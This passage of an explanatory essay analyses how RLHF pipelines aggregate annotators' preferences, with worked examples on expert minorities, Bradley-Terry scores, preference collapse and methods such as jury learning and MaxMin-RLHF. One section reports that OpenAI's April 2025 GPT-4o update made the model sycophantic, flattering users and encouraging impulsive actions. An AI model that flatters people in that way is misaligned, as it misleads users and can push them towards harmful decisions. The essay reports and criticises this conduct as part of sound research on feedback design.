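Developers can also remove annotators after seeing their answers. In the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, on a scale from 0 to 100. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that filtering out the more inconsistent of these annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests.

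"Inconsistent" has an unusual meaning here. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of equally many of her ratings chosen at random

A ratio well below 1 means an annotator rates requests on the same theme more similarly than requests in general. Ghafouri and colleagues split the annotators at the median ratio. They then repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and took the majority verdict, using a rating of 50 as the threshold for harmful.

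Compared with using all the annotators, using only the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half reversed it on 11 (7.3%). Neither matches the reported 18.6%. The two counts combined would come close, at 28 of 150, and so would 17 of 91 if the analysis covered only 91 requests. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain the 18.6%, so 11% is the safer estimate. Even that probably overstates the effect of filtering, because a random half of the annotators would also reverse some close verdicts.

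The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average, so keeping only their answers would remove noise but also make the standard stricter.

Filtering out annotators with high inconsistency ratios could also remove experts. For example, one question about nuclear reactors might be answered in any textbook, while another would help someone cause an accident. An engineer might rate them 5 and 95, while a layperson who finds both alarming might rate each 80. The engineer's ratings vary more within the theme, so she may well have the higher inconsistency ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't measure expertise in the subjects of the requests, and they leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

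Some annotators do answer arbitrarily. In PRISM, another dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Repeating a question catches such answers without penalising the engineer for telling two cases apart.

### One annotator per comparison

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers usually collected only one label per comparison so that they could cover as many comparisons as possible. Taking the most common answer from three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Agreement would have risen to about 81% if each annotator had disagreed with the researchers independently and all comparisons had been equally hard. The smaller gain may mean that the annotators had some disagreements with the researchers in common, which extra votes can't remove.

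Collecting only one label per comparison also makes it hard to find groups of annotators. Jin and Zhu could look for clusters because three or more people had answered each question. If each comparison goes to only one person, no two annotators answer the same question, so their rate of agreement can't be calculated. A developer could still look for similar habits across different comparisons, such as a tendency to choose the longer reply, but only with a record of who gave each answer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a broad class of methods can't reliably use anonymous comparisons to estimate how much preferences vary between people. Pairs of answers from the same person are enough, even if the two answers concern different requests.

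Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) observe in *Crowd-PrefRL* that datasets for studying diverse preferences typically lack the necessary combination of annotator identifiers and several labels per item, perhaps because of the cost. Their method found minority groups, but only among simulated annotators.

Even a small set of tasks shared by all annotators can be useful. *WebGPT* (2021) reports that OpenAI had every annotator complete the same 100 or so tasks for WebGPT, a system that answers questions by browsing the web. The researchers used these tasks to monitor agreement, and they could also have used the answers to look for groups of like-minded annotators among the 56 contractors.

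### How many comparisons experts need

A reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies. Only their difference matters, and it equals the logarithm of the odds that an annotator prefers A. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. With many comparisons of the same two replies, the fitted difference would equal the logarithm of the observed odds.

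Suppose that reply A is fluent but recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, while reply B is plainer and correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists the preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in such data, and suggests labels from experts as one remedy. General annotators prefer A 60% of the time, and experts prefer B 95% of the time. If experts supply a share x of the comparisons, the share that favours A is

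0.60 × (1 − x) + 0.05 × x = 0.60 − 0.55x

This falls below one half when x is greater than 0.10 / 0.55, or about 18.2%.

| Experts' share of comparisons | Comparisons favouring A | r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 54.5% | 0.18 |
| 18.2% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 30% | 43.5% | −0.26 |
| 50% | 32.5% | −0.73 |

The majority-cluster strategy would choose A as long as general annotators were the larger group, and the expert-cluster strategy would choose B however few the experts were. The reward model instead behaves like a count of all the comparisons, so a minority that agrees strongly can outweigh a majority with a weak preference. Experts have less influence when the wrong answer is more convincing to general annotators. If general annotators prefer A 75% of the time, experts must make 36% of the comparisons for B to win, and at 90% they must make 47%.

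A group's influence depends on how many comparisons it supplies, and a few people can supply many. About five contractors provided half of WebGPT's data. If experts make up 20% of the annotators but each does half as many comparisons as the others, perhaps because they check the facts, they supply only 11% of the comparisons and the reward model favours A.

The experts' influence also depends on which comparisons they do. Experts who supply 5% of all comparisons have too little influence if their work is spread evenly across the data. But if medical questions make up a tenth of the data and the medical experts work only on those, they supply half of the medical comparisons. Because the reward model receives the request as well as the reply as input, it can learn to prefer replies like B on medical questions.

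A developer could instead give experts' answers more weight. The workshop paper *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry formula for how well each annotator's feedback is likely to reflect her true preferences, given what she knows. In the dose example, halving the weight of each general annotator's comparison would lower the share that experts need from 18% to 10%. Whoever sets such weights has to decide how much expertise should count, a decision that the standard procedure lets developers avoid.

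### What anonymous comparisons conceal

When experts supply 10% of the comparisons, 54.5% of the answers favour A. The figure would be the same if there were no experts and everyone leaned slightly towards A. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that anonymous two-way choices can't distinguish these cases. An even split, for example, may come from people who are guessing, from two groups with fixed and opposite preferences, or from people who find the replies equally good but have to pick one.

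Asking the same people again would reveal lasting differences between them. In the dose example, two different annotators would disagree about 49.6% of the time. One annotator who answered twice, without remembering her first answer, would contradict herself about 44.2% of the time, because the experts nearly always repeat their choice. Without lasting differences, the two rates would be equal. The gap is small, so a developer would need more than 330 repeated answers for the gap to be twice its standard error. A "no preference" option would identify the people who see no difference between the replies. Neither method would show that the people who consistently choose B are experts.

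Some procedures for cleaning data could make a minority harder still to detect. *RLTHF* (2025) used a model to find labels that looked wrong in two public datasets, and reversed 25% of the labels in one and 20% in the other. Systems trained on the altered labels improved more than systems trained on the originals, so many of the reversed labels probably were mistakes. But in the dose example with 10% experts, the reward model scores A above B, so the same rule would turn every vote for B into a vote for A.

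### Training on the scores

The language model doesn't just reproduce the split among annotators. In the last step, OpenAI's procedure rewards high scores and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A number called β sets the size of the penalty. For two replies to the same request, the best possible result under this rule is

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

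Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often, and experts supplied 10% of the comparisons, so that A scores 0.18 higher than B. If β is 1, the trained system writes A 54.5% of the time, which matches how often the annotators preferred A. That share rises to 86% if β is 0.1 and to more than 99.9% if β is 0.02. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse".

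The same amplification helps experts once they supply enough comparisons. If they supply 30% and β is 0.1, the system would write the correct dose about 93% of the time, even though 43.5% of all comparisons favoured the wrong one. Real training stops short of the theoretical optimum, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

Direct preference optimisation omits the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains. It has the same objective as training with a reward model, so in theory it would amplify a small lead in the same way.

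### Hidden context and the Borda count

When annotators compare only two replies, the reward model scores the one that wins more comparisons higher, but with three or more replies the result also depends on what else the annotators compared. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows this for data with "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the annotators' answers but isn't part of the reward model's input. An annotator's expertise is hidden context whenever developers pool everyone's comparisons.

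They prove that the Bradley-Terry method then ranks replies by their Borda count, the average probability that a reply beats each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of replies is equally common. The best-fitting scores must correctly predict each reply's average win rate, so a reply that wins more often on average gets a higher score, even if it loses the direct comparison with its closest rival.

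In a simpler version of the dose example, everyone answers consistently, and experts supply 40% of the comparisons. General annotators prefer the fluent wrong reply A to the correct reply B, and experts prefer B. A wins the direct comparison by 60 to 40. What happens next depends on the third reply:

- **A vague reply that mentions no dose.** General annotators rank it last, and experts rank it below B but above A. A's average is 0.60, and B's is (0.40 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.70, so the reward model favours B.
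- **A clumsier reply with the same wrong dose as A.** Everyone prefers A to it, and general annotators prefer it to B. A's average is (0.60 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.80, and B's is 0.40, so the reward model favours A.

Experts need more than a third of the comparisons in the first case and more than two thirds in the second. If the AI system produces many fluent replies with the same mistake, those replies help the best wrong one win. The developers' choice of replies to compare can therefore change the experts' influence even when the annotators stay the same.

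A Borda count also does not measure how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to university. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but the other students could miss out on money they need for university.

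For instance, if 80% of students each lose 1 point of benefit from seeing the information and 20% each gain 10, mentioning the grant produces an average gain of 1.2 points but loses four comparisons out of five. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data, because a choice between two replies doesn't show how much the person prefers one. The low-income students can lose out without being experts, since it is enough that the answer matters more to them.

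Annotators who understood the procedure could exploit it by misreporting their preferences. In the first case above, if general annotators claimed to prefer the vague reply to B, B's average would fall from 0.70 to 0.40 and A would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested reward models on real data in which the hidden context was the instruction the annotators had received. In one half of the data, annotators chose the more helpful and honest reply, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. On requests designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, a reward model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful reply higher 52.4% of the time, one trained on the harmlessness data 3.7%, and one trained on both 25.1%. The combined model had learned a compromise that matched neither set of instructions. Groups of annotators with different standards could have a similar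 effect, although here the researchers knew where the two standards came from.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In one clear public case, feedback from ChatGPT users outweighed the doubts of experts on OpenAI's own staff. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

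Part of the problem arose in training. OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether replies are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour replies that agree with them, so the new signal probably made the model agree with users more.

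The rest of the problem was the decision to release the update. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. These impressions were OpenAI's only reason to hold back the update. It released the update because of the users' response, and later said this was "the wrong call".

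OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, went further and called any training on thumbs-up data risky.

The release resembles the majority-cluster strategy because OpenAI followed the larger group when a smaller, more experienced one had doubts. But no model had inferred the groups from patterns of answers, and nobody had calculated an expertise score. The testers were experienced designers who knew OpenAI's written principles for model behavior. Those principles discourage sycophancy, so the testers were well placed to notice it.

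The two groups had also answered different questions. Users who clicked thumbs-up were reacting to one reply, while the testers were judging the model's general behavior. Users could have enjoyed the flattery and still agreed with the testers that a chatbot shouldn't encourage impulsive decisions. In that case, the disagreement was partly about what to measure, and choosing one group's answer would not have resolved it.

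The case isn't strong evidence for following experts either. OpenAI's account covers one release that went wrong, so we can't tell from it how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. The testers also noticed that something was wrong but didn't identify what. OpenAI has since promised to block releases because of such concerns even when users' responses look good. This gives testers less power than the expert-cluster strategy would, because they still can't approve a release that fails the other checks.

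## Procedures that do not give the answer to one group

OpenAI has promised to block releases over testers' concerns, which divides the decision between its users and its testers. Several other procedures also avoid giving every answer to one group. Each still depends on a choice about whose judgement counts, though that choice can be hard to see.

### Keeping one label per cluster

The simplest alternative is to stop merging the labels. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish weak perspectivism, in which organisers collect many labels but merge them before training, from strong perspectivism, in which they keep all the labels through training or testing. Organisers can keep all the labels by copying each item into the training data once for every label it received. A merged label may not represent any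 annotator very well. In one radiology study that the paper describes, 13 experts diagnosed 427 images, and none agreed with the majority's diagnosis on more than 89% of them.

Keeping one label per cluster is a compromise between one label per item and one per person. Belay and colleagues do this using only the labels and anonymous annotator numbers:

1. For each pair of annotators, calculate how far they agree on the items they both labelled.
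2. Group annotators who agree with K-means.
3. For each item, take the most common label within each cluster. If there is a tie, ask a further annotator.
4. Train a classifier to predict each cluster's label.

They set the number of clusters to the smallest number of labels that any item received, usually three. That number depends on how the organisers shared out the work, so it may not match the number of different standards the annotators used.

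Belay and colleagues tested the approach on 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. In 25 of the datasets, the same few people had labelled every item, so each person counted as a cluster. Only the other 15 datasets test the clustering, and the table gives average macro-F1 scores for those. For each category, F1 combines the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of F1 over the categories. A classifier trained on majority-vote labels averaged 52.7.

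| How the classifier was trained | One output per annotator | One output per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 51.8 | 61.4 |
| One classifier giving several labels | 54.9 | 65.0 |
| One classifier with several tasks | 57.2 | 64.1 |

Clustering clearly worked better than modelling each annotator separately, probably because some annotators had labelled too few items to train on. Its advantage over majority vote is less certain. In the Mozambican Portuguese sentiment data, 66% of the texts are neutral, so a classifier that always answered "neutral" would score about 26.5, which is what the majority-vote classifier scored. On Nigerian Pidgin sentiment and English hate speech, the majority-vote classifier also scored within about 0.2 points of what it would get by always giving the most common label. It seems to have learned almost nothing on these three datasets, and without them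 the best clustered method's advantage over it falls from 12 points to 6.

The test also can't show whether clustering preserves minority views. Belay and colleagues let the clusters vote on each item and compare the winning label with the majority-vote label, so the scores measure only agreement with the majority.

Giving every cluster one vote, whatever its size, is a choice about whose judgement counts. K-means grouped the 11 annotators of the Nigerian Pidgin data into clusters of three, three and five. One cluster had labels for only 1,266 of about 11,200 training texts, but its vote counted as much as those of the clusters with labels for 8,208 and 9,736. If K-means had split a cluster of like-minded annotators in two, they would have had two votes out of four.

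An organiser can publish the cluster labels instead of holding a vote. This leaves the choice to whoever uses the dataset, who knows what the labels are for. Someone must still choose a single answer if the labels are used for moderation, because a post has to be either deleted or left up.

### Letting the person who deploys the system name a panel

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) have the system's user choose openly whose judgments count. The user specifies the makeup of a jury, usually of twelve, by traits such as gender, race or political affiliation. The system draws annotators with those traits from the dataset, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same makeup and reports the median result, along with how often the juries would have decided differently.

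The predictions come from a model that combines a language model with a recommender system, the same kind of method that Jin and Zhu used to model taste. Gordon and colleagues trained it on 107,620 social media comments. Five annotators from a pool of 17,280 rated the toxicity of each comment from 0 to 4. A standard classifier missed an individual's rating by 0.90 points on average. Adding the annotators' demographic traits reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their rating histories reduced it to 0.61. Traits account for less than a third of the improvement, so a practitioner who picks jurors by traits has only loose control over their judgements.

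The standard classifier was also less accurate for some groups than for others. Its average error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.87 for White annotators, while the jury model's errors were 0.65 and 0.60. For 550 comments that ten people had rated, the jury model's predicted average was off by 0.27 points and the standard classifier's by 0.41.

Gordon and colleagues imagine the founder of a social network who lets her community agree on a jury, with four of the twelve seats reserved for members of whichever group a discussion concerns. Whether four seats are enough depends on how the jury reaches its verdict. Suppose those four jurors recognise a comment as a threat and rate it 4, while the other eight rate it 0. If a comment counts as toxic when its average rating is above 1, four seats are enough, because the average is 1.33. If the jury decides by majority vote instead, seven jurors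 must recognise the threat.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries, and analysed the choices of 16. The annotators of a typical comment in the dataset were 74% White. About three quarters of the members of the moderators' juries were non-White, 2.9 times the share among those annotators, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as large. Using these juries changed the classification of 14% of comments. The new classifications aren't necessarily better, and there is no independent record of which comments were toxic to check them against.

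The form may also have influenced the juries. It offered seven options for race, and most moderators said they wanted diversity and equal representation. Someone who spread the seats evenly across the options would give White jurors about a seventh of the seats, but a quarter if the form had only four options.

A practitioner can also select jurors only by traits that the dataset records. If nobody asked the annotators whether they knew Chicago's gang signs, she can't reserve seats for those who do. Jury learning also doesn't give her the right to choose the jury. If a company fills the seats with people who share its views, its classifier will still reflect those views, although outsiders can object more easily if the company publishes the jury's composition.

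### Looking for answers that several clusters accept

Another approach is to look for answers that people with different standards can all accept. Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements, groups participants by their votes and scores statements by "group-informed consensus". For each group, it estimates the probability that a member agrees with a statement, then multiplies these probabilities. A statement that one group rejects gets a low score however popular it is with the others.

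Suppose 80 general annotators and 20 medical experts say which of three replies to a question about a medicine they would accept.

| Reply | General annotators | Experts | People accepting | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, with the wrong dose | 90% | 5% | 73 | 0.045 |
| Vague, with no dose | 60% | 50% | 58 | 0.30 |
| Plain, with the correct dose | 20% | 95% | 35 | 0.19 |

Counting people selects the wrong dose. The product selects the vague reply, which both clusters tolerate, because the experts in effect veto the dangerous answer and the general annotators veto the correct one. The correct reply would win only if about 32% of the general annotators accepted it, and someone would first have to teach them what the experts know.

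The method works best when there are many possible answers, since some of them may suit everyone. It helps little with a yes-or-no label. If 80% of one cluster says that a raincoat is fashion and 80% of another says that it isn't, both answers score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With two clusters and two options, yes has the larger product whenever the clusters' shares of yes add up to more than 1, so the rule is equivalent to averaging the shares without weighting them by cluster size.

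Agreement between clusters is better evidence than agreement within one, because people with different standards are less likely to make the same mistakes. Clusters can still agree on a wrong answer if they share a misconception. The veto also protects only groups that the clustering has found. If the 20 experts were spread over two large clusters of general annotators, the wrong dose could easily win in both. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) warn in *MaxMin-RLHF* that consensus-based methods might underrepresent marginalised groups.

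### Training with more than one reward model

A developer can also model the groups separately during training. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how to train a reward model for each annotator or, when there is too little data for that, for each cluster of annotators. A larger cluster provides more data for its reward model but hides more of the differences between its members.

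If the system then uses the reward model for each user's own cluster, nobody has to choose between the clusters. This is attractive for questions of taste, such as reply length, but it is a poor solution for the medicine question, because a user in the general cluster would get the fluent reply with the wrong dose. The developer therefore still has to decide which differences between users should affect the replies.

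Park and colleagues also consider combining the reward models into one, using rules from social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision. Annotators may then exaggerate to pull the result towards their own view, much as people give extreme ratings online. To make honest answers in each annotator's interest, they propose attaching costs to feedback. This assumes that annotators care about those costs and about how close the combined opinion is to their own.

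Chakraborty and colleagues want one system that serves every group, and they protect whichever group it currently serves worst:

1. Start with several reward models, and assign each annotator to the one that best predicts her choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of its own annotators. Repeat both steps until the assignments settle.
3. Find the group whose reward model gives the current system the lowest average score.
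4. Adjust the system to raise that group's score, and return to step 3.

Chakraborty and colleagues first show why a single reward model is inadequate. They used GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, to simulate annotators from two groups with conflicting preferences, and varied the sizes of the groups. The table gives the percentage of each group's choices that a single reward model predicted correctly.

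| Ratio of the groups | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 |
| 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 |
| 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 |
| 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 |

When the larger group outnumbered the smaller one two to one, the reward model predicted the smaller group's preferences no better than guessing. At ten to one it did worse than guessing, so training on its scores would push the system away from what the smaller group wanted.

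The method for finding groups assigned every simulated annotator to the correct group after four rounds. Chakraborty and colleagues then compared the trained systems' replies with those of the starting model. According to GPT-4, which also acted as judge, the second group preferred the MaxMin system's replies 56% to 60% of the time in three datasets, compared with 45% to 46% for a system trained with a single reward model on data in which the first group was ten times larger. The first group did no worse under MaxMin.

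Much of this advantage may come from balanced data. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the two groups as equally large in the original data, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on equal numbers. The second group preferred that system's replies 52% to 54% of the time. Each figure is based on about 50 requests, which gives a standard error of around 7 points, so the remaining difference could be due to chance. The experiment shows that the method can separate groups when each follows a clear instruction, but human annotators who mix standards and make mistakes would be harder to sort.

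The worst-group rule also has a problem that more data wouldn't solve. It compares scores across groups, but the Bradley-Terry formula determines only the differences between scores within a group. Adding the same number to all of a group's scores changes no predictions, but it can change which group seems worst served.

| Reply | General annotators' score | Experts' score | Lower score | Lower score after adding 2 for general annotators |
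|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, with the wrong dose | 2 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Vague, with no dose | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Plain, with the correct dose | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

If the system must give one reply, the rule chooses the vague one under the original scores and the correct one under the changed scores, even though the annotators' comparisons fit both sets equally well. The developer has to choose a common zero, for instance by treating the starting model's replies as equally good for every group, and this choice helps determine which groups the rule protects.

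Protecting the worst-served group makes sense when its members have the most to lose, like the low-income students who need to hear about the Pell Grant. But the rule applies regardless of why a group is dissatisfied, so a group that firmly believes in the wrong dose and strongly dislikes being corrected gets the same protection as the experts.

### Sending questions to people who know the subject

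Developers could avoid some of these conflicts by not asking people about subjects they don't understand. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, point out that an answer's reliability depends on both the person and the part of the task. For example, a doctor may judge doses well but computer code badly. Methods that treat all feedback as coming from one source can't use these differences.

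*Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) tests how much it helps to choose whom to ask. In a conference recommendation task, one version of an algorithm chose which of several teachers to question, while another was given a random teacher each time. The version that chose its teachers consistently earned more, and the random version typically failed to find the best option. This supports routing questions to particular teachers when they differ in how informative their answers are but want the same result. If they wanted different results, the choice of teacher would partly determine the goal.

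In the earlier example of the fluent reply with the wrong dose, the reward model favoured the correct reply once experts supplied more than about 18% of the comparisons. A routing system that recognised only half of the medical questions and sent them to experts would easily exceed that level if the reward model treated all medical questions alike. But the questions the routing system missed would probably be unusual, such as a request for a bedtime routine that mentions sleeping pills, and on those questions the reward model might learn from the general annotators instead.

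Someone also has to classify each question. "Is this joke about wheelchair users harmful?" could go to wheelchair users, specialists in discrimination law or a sample of the public. Choosing one of these groups largely settles whose answer counts before anyone answers.

Routing requires a developer to know who the experts are. Chhan and colleagues show how a developer might at least detect a minority that nobody has identified. They simulated 15 people comparing a hopping robot's movements. Eleven wanted it to run forward fast, and four wanted it to jump high. The method calculates a weight for each person from how their answers vary with everyone else's. Early in the robot's training, a threshold near zero separated the two groups' weights. In another simulation, with groups of 110 and 40 people, the method also detected that there were two groups and estimated each group's preferences with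 an error of about 1% or less.

Later in training, the robot learned to run and jump at the same time. Movements that pleased one group then pleased the other, so there was no disagreement left to resolve and the method no longer found two groups. A developer who checks for minorities only once could therefore miss them, because the outputs people compare determine whether a minority is visible.

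To produce one label, Chhan and colleagues multiply each person's vote by her weight and add up the results. This gave fewer errors than majority vote in about 90% of their simulated crowds. But a negative weight makes a person's vote count against the answer she chose, so if the minority were experts, their votes for the correct answer would support the wrong one. Chhan and colleagues assume that most people judge by the true goal, so the method gives a developer no reason to follow a minority it has found. It also needs every person to answer every question, which would be expensive with real experts.

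### Choosing a strategy for each question

An organiser could instead use both of Jin and Zhu's strategies, taking the expert group's answer on questions of fact and the largest group's on questions of taste. The organiser could sort the questions using Jin and Zhu's measure of subjectivity, the expected number of correct answers. The organiser would treat a yes-or-no question as one of fact if the estimate was near one, and as one of taste if it was near two.

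The table uses the earlier example of three experts and seven ordinary annotators, in which 70% of users share the large group's standard. It compares using one strategy throughout with choosing a strategy for each question. The last column shows how often the organiser can sort a question wrongly before the better single strategy does just as well.

| Questions where standards differ | Users satisfied by the better single strategy | Every question sorted correctly | 20% of questions sorted wrongly | Break-even error rate |
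|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 86% | 83% | 13% |
| 30% | 73% | 80% | 76% | 36% |
| 43% | 66% | 76% | 72% | 50% |
| 70% | 62% | 68% | 63% | 25% |

Choosing between the largest group and the most expert group separately for each question helps most when the dataset has many factual questions and many of other kinds. If nearly all the questions are factual, choosing this way helps little, and it can do more harm than good even when the estimates it relies on are fairly accurate.

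Following the large group on a question where the standards agree loses 18.6 percentage points of satisfied users, and following the experts where the standards differ loses 24.2. The organiser should follow the experts when the probability that the standards differ on that question is below 18.6 / (18.6 + 24.2), or 43%. This is the same crossing point as for the whole dataset, and it moves in the same way if some users' losses matter more than others'.

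That probability is hard to estimate from only a few answers per question. If 70% of people would say yes and 30% no, five annotators will all give the same answer about 17% of the time, and the question will look like a matter of fact. If everyone shares one standard but each person makes a mistake 20% of the time, five annotators will disagree about 67% of the time. A model that also uses information from other questions can do better than one that uses these five answers alone, but it needs people with enough answers in common.

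Asking for more detailed answers may help. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) describe an abortion policy and a traffic policy that each have 60% approval. On a finer scale, the answers about abortion might cluster at the extremes and those about traffic near the middle. They asked 39 people in Thailand to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, and used the answers from about half of the people to predict those from the other half.

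With yes-or-no answers, a trained model needed almost as many people as simple averaging did to make equally good predictions. It needed about 44% fewer people than averaging with five-point answers, and about 54% fewer with 11-point answers. An organiser could therefore learn more about the spread of opinion by offering a scale than by training a better model on yes-or-no answers. But the spread doesn't show why people disagree, because a strong rating on an agreement scale can reflect a misconception as easily as a preference.

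Shared misconceptions are the most serious problem for this approach, because they cause errors where the experts are most useful. If most annotators share the misconception about vitamin D and fractures, the model may treat their disagreement with the few who know better as a matter of taste and rate the question as highly subjective. The organiser would then take the largest group's answer, which is false. Sorting 20% of questions wrongly would be tolerable in many datasets if the errors were random, but if they all fell on medical questions, most of the medical labels could be wrong. Someone who knows the subject should review the questions with the highest subjectivity estimates before the organiser accepts the largest group's answers to them.
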